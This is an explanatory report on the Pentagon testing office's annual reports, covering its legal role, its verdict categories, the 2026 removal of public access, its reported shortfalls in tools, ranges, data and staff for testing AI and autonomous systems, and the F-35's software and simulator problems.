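# DOT&E annual report findings on AI-enabled and software-intensive defense systems

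## The Pentagon's testing office and its annual report

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) tells the US Secretary of Defense and Congress whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The abbreviation also refers to the director's office. Every year DOT&E sends Congress a report on the tests of the preceding fiscal year (FY), which ends on September 30. The reports cover tanks, missiles and chemical detectors, as well as command networks, payroll software and drones. They are one of the few public records of how such systems performed when ordinary troops used them.

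### Why Congress created the office

Congress created the position in September 1983, after a 91 to 5 vote in the Senate. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross recalled that Congress acted because the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The M16 had gone to the troops in a hurry, with known ammunition and jamming problems. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Responsible Statecraft that the office grew out of stories of soldiers and Marines "dying with M16s in their hands" (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*).

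To address this, Congress created a testing director with no stake in the weapons being tested. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* makes the director and staff independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. The director is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. A president who fires a director must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, has access to whatever department records the job needs, and can place observers at any operational test.

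Section 139 also requires the director to submit an annual report by January 31. The report goes at the same time to Congress, the Secretary of Defense, the secretaries of the military departments and the two under secretaries who handle acquisition and research. It must summarize the year's operational and live-fire testing (live-fire tests use real munitions to measure how much damage a system can take or inflict). It must also list waivers and departures from agreed test requirements, with any concerns about them. The director may add comments on ranges, equipment and money for testing. The reporting requirement once had an expiry date, which Congress postponed twice and then removed in December 2021. DOT&E submitted the FY2025 report on March 13, 2026, nearly six weeks late (DOT&E, 2026).

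### Who tests what

Several organizations handle a weapon before DOT&E gives its opinion. Developmental testing comes early and checks whether the system meets its technical specifications, such as the range a radar must have under the contract. Congress allows the director only to advise on this work, which keeps the office from evaluating a design it helped to shape.

The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is fit for use in combat "by typical military users." Each service has its own agency to conduct these tests, and contractor employees who worked on a system may not run them, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the companion law, section 4171. A weakness of this arrangement is that the military testers "ultimately answer to the service," Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible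 Statecraft. Their superiors often want the weapon in the field soon.

DOT&E oversees the service agencies. It approves their test plans, watches tests, collects the data and writes its own evaluation. In FY2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and published 28 system evaluations, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, examines how the staff cuts of 2025 limited this work. DOT&E does this work for programs on its oversight list, which held 173 systems at the end of FY2025. A program gets onto the list because it is expensive, because Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical combat capability or a militarily significant change. Using AI is not a criterion in itself, so a cheap AI tool that attracts little attention could reach troops without DOT&E reviewing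 it.

DOT&E cannot legally shut down a program when it finds problems, officials told CNN in a story that KTVZ carried. It still has some leverage, because a major program may not go beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete, under section 4171, which Counsel Stack reproduces in *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. Once testing is complete, the Pentagon's leaders and Congress decide whether to proceed, even if the results are bad.

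### What the verdicts mean

DOT&E's main verdicts are that a system is or is not operationally effective, suitable and survivable. An invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose a company builds an image-recognition aid that draws a box around enemy vehicles on a tank crew's screen. It finds 95 percent of the vehicles in 10,000 stored photographs. The contract required 90 percent, so the aid passes its developmental test. Then a regular tank company uses it at night for a week on a desert range, while an opposing force jams the radio link that carries video from a drone. Frames arrive late or smeared. The aid draws boxes around burnt-out wrecks and misses trucks under netting. By the third day, most crews have switched it off because they find targets faster without it.

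DOT&E would call this aid not effective, meaning that the crews could not do their mission with it. The 95 percent does not rescue it, because DOT&E assesses the unit equipped with the system, and a good algorithm on a bad video link is no use to a tank crew. Suitability is about whether people can use the system and keep it running. If the aid freezes every two hours and only a contractor can restart it, it is not suitable, however sharp its eye. Survivability is about withstanding attack, including cyberattack. If a team of friendly hackers gets in through a maintenance laptop and changes what the aid counts as a vehicle, the aid fails there too. (For weapons DOT&E also judges lethality, the ability to destroy the target.)

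DOT&E judges the adequacy of a test separately from the performance of the system, so an adequate test can still lead to a damning verdict. If the same aid did well with a single hand-picked crew in daylight, on a range where jamming was not permitted, DOT&E would still find the test inadequate, or adequate only in part. The test would not have shown how the aid performs at night under jamming, so even a good system could be left without a verdict.

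In FY2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and not adequate in four. Causes of the shortfalls included test versions that differed from the fielded system and ranges that could not create realistic conditions. In ten of that year's 28 evaluation reports, the office lacked the data to reach at least one of its verdicts. Readers can easily mistake a missing verdict for a pass.

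Simulation can fill some of the gaps but cannot replace field tests. PolicyRisk notes that a test relying only on computer models does not legally count as operational testing. DOT&E still wants more simulation because no range can reproduce every combat scenario. It requires each simulation to be accredited, which means someone must check it against real data and formally accept it for a stated testing purpose. In FY2025 the office disapproved one test plan and one test master plan, the document that lays out a program's whole testing effort, because neither provided enough resources to check the models.

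### How to read a report

The format has changed little in recent years. The report opens with the director's introduction, a statement of the office's mission and an executive summary. It then has a chapter on test and evaluation resources, followed by the program articles, grouped by military department. The next chapters cover activities that DOT&E manages itself, such as cyber assessments. An appendix contains the oversight list and the service secretaries' comments.

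These parts contain different kinds of evidence, and many imprecise quotations of the reports come from confusing them. The introduction and the resources chapter mostly contain judgment. Carroll P. Quade, who was performing the duties of the director, wrote in the FY2025 introduction that the department needs sustained investment to imitate AI-enabled threats on its ranges. This is a well-informed opinion, because his office reads every major test plan, but it is not a measurement or evidence that any particular AI system failed. The introduction also lists what DOT&E promises to do "over the next year."

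Test results are in the program articles, which fill more than 250 pages of the FY2025 report, compared with eight for the resources chapter. Readers have to check what each article is based on, because some programs had a full operational test during the year, some had only an early assessment, and for others DOT&E can do little more than describe the schedule and the plan.

The service comments come from the military services that own the weapons. Before 2019, the service secretaries could comment if they wished. Congress then required the director to request their comments and publish them, though the director can still publish the report without late ones, according to the conference report in Wifcon's *Modification of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation Report*. A comment may correct a fact or announce a repair, but the service is an interested party, so its word that it has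 fixed a fault is weaker evidence than a new test.

The latest report, for FY2025, refers to the "Department of War" (DoW) and the "SecWar," where earlier reports use "Department of Defense" (DoD) for the same department. The Congressional Research Service describes the new name as a secondary designation under an executive order of September 2025, and section 139 still uses the old one.

### Software, autonomy and AI

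The reports often treat three overlapping kinds of system together. The FY2025 introduction, for example, lists "software, autonomy and artificial intelligence" among new capabilities, along with hypersonics and directed energy.

A software-intensive system is one whose main functions depend on software and change when someone updates it. The Army's personnel and pay system is an example, and it need not use AI. An autonomous system chooses and carries out some actions without a person directing each one. It may do so by fixed rules, like a drone that turns for home whenever it loses its radio link. In an AI-enabled system, machine learning or another AI method performs part of the mission. The tank crew's image-recognition aid is AI-enabled but hardly autonomous, since it only draws boxes and the crew decides how to respond.

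All three share some testing problems. For example, an update after the test can change any of these systems, which makes the old verdict less reliable. Other problems are specific to machine learning. A pay system that computes a wrong allowance has a faulty rule that an engineer can find and correct. An image recognizer that misses trucks under netting may have no faulty code, and the remedy may be new training data, which can change its performance on everything else. A finding that a command network crashes too often is therefore good evidence about military software but tells readers little about military AI.

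DOT&E arranges its articles by service and program, which does not help readers keep the categories apart. None of the program titles in the FY2021, FY2024 and FY2025 reports contains the words "artificial intelligence." Any findings about AI in a given system appear within an article about a vehicle, an aircraft or a network.

### What the public can see

Public access to the reports has long been uneven. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the Pentagon kept them off its public website, although anyone could get a printed copy. Tom Christie, the director from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work." Christie favored putting the reports back online.

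DOT&E's web page for FY2021 offered two versions of the annual report, one public and one "controlled unclassified," a label for information that is not secret but that the government restricts. Opening the controlled version required a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card. Warren objected that the public version would leave out details that bear on whether weapons are safe and effective, as Defense Daily reported in *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*. In December 2022 Congress amended section 139. A director who sends Congress a classified or controlled report must now also send a version free of any "safeguarding or dissemination controls." The amendment does not specify how much detail the open version must contain, so it may still be lawful to publish a thin public report alongside a fuller restricted one. By FY2024 DOT&E's page offered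 a single download and no restricted version.

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. Earlier that year, DOT&E's public index had still listed every report from FY2000 to FY2025. The current director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft that it had moved the reports to an internal network for cardholders because adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses.

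The worry has some basis, because many harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one, and AI makes them easier to combine. But the removal came very late to protect these documents, since any interested foreign intelligence service had years to download them. The files also stayed on the public site. POGO (2026) found on August 17 that anyone who knew the reports' exact addresses could still reach them, and it posted its own links. Casual readers are the most likely to lose access.

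POGO also argues that the removal "appears to violate federal laws," and it cites two. The first is section 139's requirement for a version without controls, but that clause governs what the director sends to Congress, so taking down a web link does not obviously breach it. The second fits the case better because it requires the Pentagon to post its legally required reports to Congress on a publicly accessible website. POGO does not see how a general wish for better security could override that duty. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) reports that Warren and Norcross asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and to answer their questions by August 26. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the links had been restored.

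For the older reports this is mostly an inconvenience, since copies are in circulation. But the FY2026 report, due by January 31, 2027, might not be released publicly. The defense official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft would not say whether future reports would appear only on the internal network.

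## What the reports said testers lacked: tools, ranges, data and skills

In its resources chapters and introductions from FY2019 to FY2025, DOT&E repeatedly reported four shortages related to AI and autonomy: tools for testing the software, ranges to test it on, ways to handle the data, and people with the right skills. These reports reflect the office's judgment, not test results.

### Tools

Congress gave DOT&E $150 million in the FY2019 defense appropriations act to modernize test infrastructure for areas such as hypersonic missiles, directed energy (laser and microwave weapons), AI, machine learning, robotics and cyberspace. DOT&E planned the spending with the Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office that invests in test ranges. DOT&E's director, Robert Behler, wrote in the *FY 2019 Annual Report* that the two offices had also "funded more research" into methods for testing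 AI and machine learning.

A year later, DOT&E's FY2020 *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter accounted for the whole sum. Directed energy received $57 million, hypersonics $55 million, data analytics $28 million, and "Autonomy / Cyberspace" $10 million. The "Autonomy / Cyberspace" money paid for autonomous "red team" tools, which imitate hackers attacking a network, and not for tests of autonomous weapons. The analytics money was for evaluating next-generation aircraft. Congress had named AI among the purposes of the funding, but no line in the final breakdown was for testing AI itself.

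In FY2019 the Test Resource Management Center proposed spending $10 million on tools to stress AI data-fusion algorithms, which combine readings from several sensors, such as a radar and a camera, into one picture of the surroundings. Such a tool might feed in conflicting readings or leave some out, then record when the picture goes wrong. But DOT&E reported "limited options for developing effective test tools," and in FY2020 the money went to directed energy and data analytics instead.

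Money was available for AI test tools, but the Pentagon could not find a good way to spend it. DOT&E did not explain what options it had considered, but the contrast with lasers suggests one reason. Engineers testing a laser need to measure how much energy reaches the target, and they know how to build a target board that does this. Before they can test a fusion algorithm, they must work out which of countless combinations of readings will confuse it, and these may not be the ones that would confuse a person.

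Some of the missing tools depended on unfinished research. The FY2021 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* described testing whether a system obeys ethical limits as "an open research issue" and called for more research on how to evaluate software-intensive systems under attack.

Congress then provided a much larger sum, $798 million, in the FY2022 appropriations act. According to the FY2022 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, $423 million of it was for laboratories and ranges in five areas: hypersonics, directed energy, space, targets and threats, and the electromagnetic spectrum. The other $375 million was for imitating the air defenses that modern fighters would face. AI was not among the listed areas. DOT&E described the new money in its sections on lasers and satellites, but its section on AI contains only a list of needs. (Better imitation radars could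 still help in testing an aircraft that happens to use AI.)

One of those needs was software to "load, build, and test the various AI models," a phrase that also appears in DOT&E's *FY 2023 Annual Report* (2024). That year the office also finished a review of the literature on AI testing as part of its 2023 strategy plan. DOT&E found many tools for tasks such as staging attacks on a model or detecting drift, the decline in a model's performance when its inputs change. But it found too little information to evaluate how AI-enabled systems perform in operations or whether they behave ethically. Most of the work in industry and universities had focused on collecting data to train models, which concerns developers more than testers.

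In the FY2024 edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E put less stress on the lack of tools and more on teaching test agencies "what tools exist and how to use them." By then the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was working on the lack of tools, and the services had projects of their own, including an Air Force test aircraft, the X-62A, and a Navy simulation framework for autonomous systems. The FY2025 chapter has no separate section on AI and does not ask for AI test tools by name. But DOT&E had rearranged the chapter, so the omission is weak evidence that testers now have what they need.

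### Ranges

Behler spent three years visiting test ranges. In DOT&E's *FY 2020 Annual Report*, he offered the "admittedly unscientific observation" that most of them dated from around World War II and had their last big update in the 1980s. Old ranges can still be good for testing conventional weapons such as cannons, but autonomous systems are harder to accommodate. DOT&E explained in FY2021 that a flexible system can meet a huge variety of situations, and that its behavior may change over time or emerge in ways its designers did not plan. Testers who get good results in some situations may therefore learn little about how the system will behave in others.

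Before testers fire a shell, they can calculate where it might land and keep people out of that area. An autonomous boat picks its own course, so testers need either much more empty water or a very reliable way to stop it. DOT&E warned in FY2022 that ranges would have to update their control and safety systems for live tests of AI, particularly where crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together.

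Radio spectrum is scarce too. A test of several drones may need frequencies for the operators' commands, the signal that aborts a flight and the data the drones send back. In a realistic test, an opposing force will jam some of these frequencies. The government has also been selling commercial companies frequencies that the ranges use. DOT&E raised this as a concern in FY2021, FY2022 and FY2023.

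In the FY2025 edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E combined these needs in one request. It asked for ranges where several unmanned systems could operate at once in "safe spaces with spectrum allocation and instrumentation." It also asked for surrogates (stand-ins for enemy equipment or forces) that are always available and continuously updated. Surrogates need updating because a real enemy would adapt, and developers can tune a system to beat an opponent that always behaves the same way.

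In August 2023, the testing office released a report that found none of the national ranges ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, according to *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024). The office responded by turning to portable testing kits. These could help with missing instruments, but they cannot supply airspace or free up a radio frequency.

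Even with a perfect range, testers would need thousands of live runs to show that a system's error rate is very low, and no service will pay for that many runs of every system. If an autonomous vehicle completes 30 independent runs without choosing a forbidden target, testers can rule out only an error rate above about 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 clean runs, all in conditions like those of combat, and a software update might force them to start again. Yet DOT&E wrote in FY2021 that ethical concerns could keep a lethal system out of use unless tests established "exceptionally high confidence" in its behavior.

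DOT&E requested simulated ranges every year from FY2022 to FY2025. In FY2022 it wanted a mix of live and virtual testing that could put an AI system through enough scenarios. In FY2023 it asked for a synthetic undersea environment for underwater drones. In FY2024 it gave more detailed reasons for simulating maritime systems. An autonomous vessel senses its surroundings differently at the surface and below it, and it has to make many decisions in a crowded setting. Live tests of these abilities are slow, and safety rules limit them. DOT&E proposed a simulation that could run the vessel's actual software and hardware, so that testers could examine how the vessel's own systems make decisions. In FY2025 it repeated the request for autonomous systems in general.

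A simulation is only useful if it resembles the real world, and DOT&E disclosed in the *Introduction* to its FY2021 report that some recent live tests had "diverged significantly" from what models predicted. Simulations also take time to build. In FY2020, the F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment was more than three years behind schedule.

DOT&E tried to replace general complaints with a systematic account of what ranges could do. In late 2020 it commissioned the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study whether ranges would be adequate from 2025 to 2035. The Academies published the first part in September 2021, but the second, which was to cover advanced weapons and threats, including autonomous systems and AI, was classified. In FY2022 DOT&E planned a digital dashboard of existing and required range capabilities. By the end of FY2023 a prototype was in development,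 and DOT&E had begun a "range of the future" analysis to work out what ranges would need, given trends in technology and threats. The FY2023 report gives no findings from that analysis, and the resources chapters for FY2024 and FY2025 do not mention it.

### Data

A test of an AI component can run as planned and still fail to answer the main question. In the earlier invented example, a tank company's image-recognition aid missed trucks under netting. If the testers recorded only how many trucks the company destroyed, they would know that the unit did badly, but not whether the recognizer missed the trucks, the video arrived too late, or the crews ignored correct boxes on the screen. Only the first of these is a failure of the AI, and each needs a different repair.

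To tell these explanations apart, testers need instruments that record the video frames the aid received, the boxes it drew, what the crews did next and the trucks' actual locations. In FY2022 DOT&E called a system's input and output data "critical" for understanding both its capability and its effect on whatever acts on its decisions. The office also wanted records of the messages between people and machines. Testers can run a new version of the software on the saved frames to see whether it has improved. Otherwise, they would have to repeat the field test and could not be sure that any difference came from the software.

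Shared storage lets testers combine the data from that week in the desert with data from the developer's tests and from trials on other ranges. Without the combined data, nobody can check whether the aid fails only at night or wherever there is netting. Testers also need automated analysis, because a few cameras produce more frames than a team of analysts can look through before the next software update.

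In its FY2021 introduction, DOT&E wrote that the Pentagon lacked the means to bring its test data together, store it securely, search it and analyze it quickly, though there were several pilot projects at the time. A year later, the office still reported obstacles to sharing data among the organizations that needed it, and asked for common standards and repositories. In FY2023 it also asked for the ability to do "complex AI data collection and reduction" (reduction means turning raw recordings into usable measurements), as well as data centers and secure workstations, some of them for DOT&E itself.

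In FY2024 DOT&E found that the quality of position data in ordinary weapons tests varied from range to range and sometimes between aircraft in the same test, which made it hard to reconstruct what had happened. Poor instruments also often kept testers from finding out why systems that depend on the radio spectrum fell short. These findings are not about AI, but the same gaps would probably do more harm in tests of an image recognizer, because its mistakes are usually harder to trace than a jammed radio's.

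Two projects had made progress by then. SkyRange was converting Global Hawk drones into flying instrument platforms that could cover larger areas. CHEETAS provided software for collecting, storing and analyzing test data, and the B-52 bomber upgrade programs had used it to move data faster. DOT&E nevertheless repeated its request in FY2025 for "robust data infrastructure" and for collection tools that work with any system, which suggests that the projects' tools were not yet standard equipment.

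### Skills

In FY2019 the Pentagon was short of people who could test cybersecurity, and Behler wrote that it was losing a national competition for them. In his introduction to the FY2020 report, he wrote that testing software and cybersecurity, and managing systems that run on AI and machine learning, would take a skillset that "does not exist in DoD today." He did not think the department could build it internally, because private companies would always offer better pay and more flexibility.

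This statement was sweeping, and taken literally it would be unfair to the people already working on AI in military laboratories. Behler's passage is mainly about software and cybersecurity, with AI as one part of the problem. He proposed a federated university-affiliated research center, a network of universities and their commercial partners whose experts the Pentagon could call on when needed. He compared it to a university consortium for hypersonics that the department had just set up. In the FY2020 resources chapter, DOT&E recommended such centers for specific technologies, along with a career path for civilian testers and extra pay for rare skills.

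The resources chapters for FY2021 to FY2025 do not mention the center, but DOT&E pursued the underlying idea by asking for on-demand access to outside experts in FY2021 and partnerships with universities and industry in FY2022. A smaller effort went ahead in 2023, when an internship program that DOT&E hosted with an Army office graduated 29 students from 11 universities, mostly with cyber skills.

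In FY2021 DOT&E reported that testers' workload had risen dramatically, partly because of software-intensive and AI-enabled systems, while most of the services' test agencies planned to keep their staff about the same size through FY2028. In FY2022 it said that technical skills were also going out of date more quickly, so even a stable team would need constant retraining.

In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's FY2024 report, then acting director Raymond O'Toole described "increasing difficulties in recruiting and retaining" talent and named Google and Amazon as competitors. He conceded that the testing workforce could not realistically keep growing to match the work, and he hoped that automation, including generative AI, would take on some of it. Automation may well help with writing reports and sorting data, but experts would still be needed to check the AI's work.

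In FY2025 DOT&E described the skills gap more exactly, saying that testers needed expertise in software integration and data analytics to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems." Software integration concerns how an AI component behaves once it is connected to a real vehicle's sensors and networks, and data analytics concerns using test records to estimate how often it will fail. DOT&E had made almost the same request in FY2024. Between the two requests, the Pentagon cut nearly 100 civilian posts from DOT&E, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) recounts. DOT&E now planned to study what expertise the wider test workforce had lost.

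### Weighing the office's judgment

DOT&E has an interest in reporting shortages because better ranges and more staff would make its work easier, and it never concludes in these chapters that testers have enough. The services have the opposite interest because money they spend on testing can't buy weapons. In FY2022 the Army, Navy and Air Force each described their testing budgets as balanced or adequate, and DOT&E acknowledged that it lacked the detailed information to check. The services and DOT&E could both be right, since a service can pay for every test it has planned and still have no range where an autonomous system can be tested realistically. Consistent with this, the Marine Corps test agency called its funding adequate but also reported limits in the infrastructure, tools and workforce for evaluating AI.

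In its FY2021 introduction, DOT&E quoted its FY2000 report, which had warned that weapon technologies were "outdistancing our ability to adequately test systems." The office considered the warning still accurate. The Pentagon fielded many working weapons in those two decades, so the shortage may have been less severe than it sounds. But that record doesn't refute the complaints about AI, because testers had decades of experience with aircraft and missiles and have very little with machine learning.

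The outside sources that agree with DOT&E are less independent of it than they appear. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise for technologies like AI, but he was relaying the FY2024 report. The National Academies were more independent, but DOT&E had commissioned their study, and Behler predicted in print that they would agree with him about the state of the ranges.

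The reports are most believable where their statements do not help DOT&E get money. DOT&E disclosed that it could not find a good use for $10 million in AI test tools, and that testers did not know about tools they already had. Because it had little to gain from these admissions, they make it more likely that the AI shortages are real. They also suggest that a bigger budget would not fix every shortage.

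The size of the problem is much harder to judge. In FY2020 DOT&E estimated that adequate threat testing for space systems would cost $100 million a year. The only dollar figure for testing AI itself in its resources chapters from FY2020 to FY2025 is the $10 million that went elsewhere. DOT&E also reported that 62 percent of test plans in FY2020 noted limits on cybersecurity testing, but these chapters give no such figure for AI. An outsider therefore cannot tell how many AI-enabled systems got a weaker test because a range, an instrument or an expert was missing.

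## What tests found in software-intensive and autonomous systems

In FY2025 DOT&E judged a smaller share of systems effective and suitable than it had over the previous nine years, and a larger share survivable.

| Verdict | FY2025 | FY2016–24 | 95% interval for FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) | 15% to 65% |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) | 8% to 50% |
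| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) | 25% to 75% |

The FY2025 numbers are small because DOT&E often lacked the data to reach a verdict, and in eight reports it had not planned to give every verdict. Of the seven systems that DOT&E did not call effective, four were partially effective, which can mean that they worked in some conditions but not in others.

The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much of the results could be due to chance. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, and assumes that every system has the same probability of being judged "effective." The interval contains every value of that probability that would make a result like 4 of 11 unsurprising. For 11 systems, an observed share of 0.364 and the usual 95 percent confidence level, the interval is (0.538 ± 0.334) / 1.349, or about 15 to 65 percent. The earlier rate of 53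 percent is well inside that range, so the drop may be due to chance. The evidence for a real decline is strongest for suitability, where the earlier rate of 48 percent is only just inside the interval.

Even this calculation overstates what the numbers can show, because it treats the systems as a random sample. They are programs that were expensive or important enough for the oversight list and happened to reach a test that year. The totals also don't separate AI-enabled systems, or even software-intensive ones, from trucks and torpedoes, so nobody can use them to work out how often military AI passes.

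In FY2025, 16 of 26 tests were adequate, a share DOT&E considered comparable with the previous nine years. Some of the weaker tests had safety restrictions or kept the testers' hackers off certain networks. In other cases, a service fielded the system before any operational test. Douglas Schmidt (2024), then DOT&E's director, told a House subcommittee that poor electronic-warfare facilities had "significantly limited the breadth" of a recent assessment of the F-15 fighter's new system for detecting and countering threats.

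DOT&E's list of common problems in FY2025 begins with immature software and also includes poor reliability, bad network connections, vulnerability to cyberattack, and equipment that is hard to use. DOT&E did not count how many systems had each problem, so the list doesn't show that software was the main cause of the low scores. Individual programs provide better evidence, and the F-35 fighter has one of the longest records.

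### The F-35's six-month updates

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly in three variants. After its main development phase ended in 2018, the Pentagon's F-35 program office and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, planned to release new software every six months. Each release would add capabilities and fix existing faults. DOT&E counted 873 unresolved deficiencies in FY2019.

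The F-35 program planned to use laboratories in place of some flight testing. In the FY2021 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E found that Lockheed Martin's laboratories could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or dense groups of targets. Developmental testers often had to stop early, and operational testers were still flying the software while the program was delivering it to squadrons. As a result, pilots in combat units found serious faults that testers should have caught. DOT&E called the six-month software timeline "unsustainable," and the program moved to one-year cycles.

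The program office called its method "agile," a commercial approach in which developers release small, working improvements and learn from users. In the FY2022 *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E objected that the program had adopted the fast pace of agile development but lacked other elements of it, such as a clear definition of the minimum useful product, focused testing, and delivery of everything promised. DOT&E (2024) later concluded that trying to release software every six months had delayed new capabilities beyond their originally scheduled dates.

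The longer cycle did not solve the problem. The table, based on figures from DOT&E's FY2025 article *F-35 Lightning II*, compares the last three software versions for aircraft that have the older Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2) computers.

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First test flight to release | 13 months | 13 months | More than 45 months |
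| All planned capabilities? | Yes | No | No |

In February 2024, the operational test team stopped testing F-35 software version 30R08. According to the FY2024 *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the team had found two critical deficiencies and the software was generally unstable. Testers resumed limited work that October but did not begin full mission tests until September 2025. DOT&E described the version as "predominantly unusable" for additional operational tests during most of FY2025.

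The testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08 that year, six of them in the most severe category. Many were about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that the program had not done enough regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change. The count is not a failure rate, since a team that flies more will find more faults, but more flying does not explain why working functions broke. The newest test version was more stable, according to DOT&E, but there had been too little adequate testing to say whether 30R08 was effective.

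The F-35's newer computers, TR-3, caused more trouble. Lockheed Martin planned to deliver the first aircraft with them in July 2023, but the program completed only 32 of 205 planned developmental test flights in FY2023, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for that year. The services refused the aircraft for a year, then agreed to accept them with a reduced version of the software that pilots could use for training. The program had disabled combat functions in this version that older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025 the US services had 158 TR-3 aircraft, none of them combat-capable according to DOT&E, and nobody had completed a dedicated operational test of the configuration.

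When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance network doesn't record these resets automatically, and pilots rarely report them because the process is cumbersome. As a result, an aircraft that needs frequent resets can look as reliable in ordinary statistics as one that needs none. DOT&E wrote in FY2024 that only the contractors' engineers had tools that could identify the resets. It has recommended automatic recording in every report since FY2022.

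### A simulator six years late

F-35s are supposed to fight through dense, modern air defenses that no test range can reproduce. The Pentagon therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly simulated missions against models of enemy aircraft and missiles. DOT&E required 64 trials in it, or 42 percent of the mission trials in the F-35's initial operational test. Pilots defended against enemy aircraft in 11 trials and against cruise missiles in 22. The other 31 were attacks that combined air combat, bombing and the destruction of air defenses.

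The simulator became a bottleneck because the law requires a DOT&E evaluation before full-rate production, and DOT&E could not write it until the trials were complete. In 2015 the program office, with a Navy team, took over work on the simulator from Lockheed Martin, expecting to finish in 2017. By FY2020 the simulator was more than three years behind schedule. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021) reports that in August 2020 the program office determined that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities and could not be used for further tests. DOT&E later wrote that the government team had underestimated how much work it would take to join so many models together and check them against flight data.

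In September 2023 the F-35's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations." The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, which affected the model of the F-35, the simulated battlefield, and the models of other friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E examined how the testers would work around these deficiencies, decided the test would be adequate, and let it proceed. The testers finished all 64 trials that month.

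Waiting for a perfect simulator would have delayed the trials indefinitely, leaving no evidence about the hardest missions. But a simulator's errors repeat in every trial, whereas the weather on a test range varies from day to day. If the simulator models an enemy missile as too slow, running more trials will not correct the result. It is impossible to judge from the public description whether any of the 65 deficiencies mattered this much.

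The simulator also needs updates as the aircraft's software changes. The 2023 trials used a model of older software, and the program does not expect accreditation of the 30R08 model until FY2027. DOT&E recommended that the program pay for an updated model with every software release. Without those updates, the simulator's results will be valid only for software that pilots no longer fly.

### An adequate test with a secret result

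DOT&E finished its evaluation in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. Schmidt told Congress that the initial test had been adequate. It included 89 open-air missions, 75 weapon events, the 64 simulated trials and 24 cyber events. The public record doesn't show whether the aircraft passed, because the evaluation is classified and the redacted copy that POGO obtained has its overall conclusions blacked out.

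The parts that remain legible describe 20 open-air trials that combined air combat and bombing. The testers had planned to fly groups of four F-35s of the same variant, but according to DOT&E, too few aircraft were in working order for 13 of the 20 trials. In those trials, they flew three aircraft or mixed the variants.

The F-35 missed most of its reliability and maintenance requirements, but a fighter can miss them and still win its battles, and most of the evidence on winning is redacted. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* therefore goes too far in arguing that several of the unredacted findings were each enough to challenge a claim that the aircraft was ready for combat. POGO has a stronger point about oversight, since as of October 2024 some staff of armed services committee members still had not seen any version of the test report.

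### The maintenance network

The F-35 also depends on a large ground-based software system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which tracks each aircraft's faults, spare parts and repairs. ALIS runs on squadron servers that exchange data with national and global hubs. During the initial operational test, DOT&E watched maintainers use ALIS for their daily work and found that it "impeded, rather than facilitated, effective maintenance operations," as quoted by POGO.

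One reason was false alarms from the F-35's health-monitoring system, which is meant to detect faults but often reports faults that are not there. The program added filters to ALIS to catch these reports before they became work orders. But new aircraft software and hardware tended to produce new false alarms, and the filters lagged behind, so maintainers kept getting orders to fix things that weren't broken.

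POGO discusses this under a heading about artificial intelligence, but the DOT&E passages it quotes mention only "software based filters," so they are weak evidence about AI. An AI fault detector could have similar problems if someone updated the aircraft but not the detector.

Testers also checked whether a squadron could keep flying if it lost ALIS. In August 2023, an F-35A unit disconnected its unclassified squadron server and maintained four aircraft using only rugged laptops. It flew this way for six days, then needed three more flying days to reconcile its records. The maintainers found Lockheed Martin's instructions useful but incomplete.

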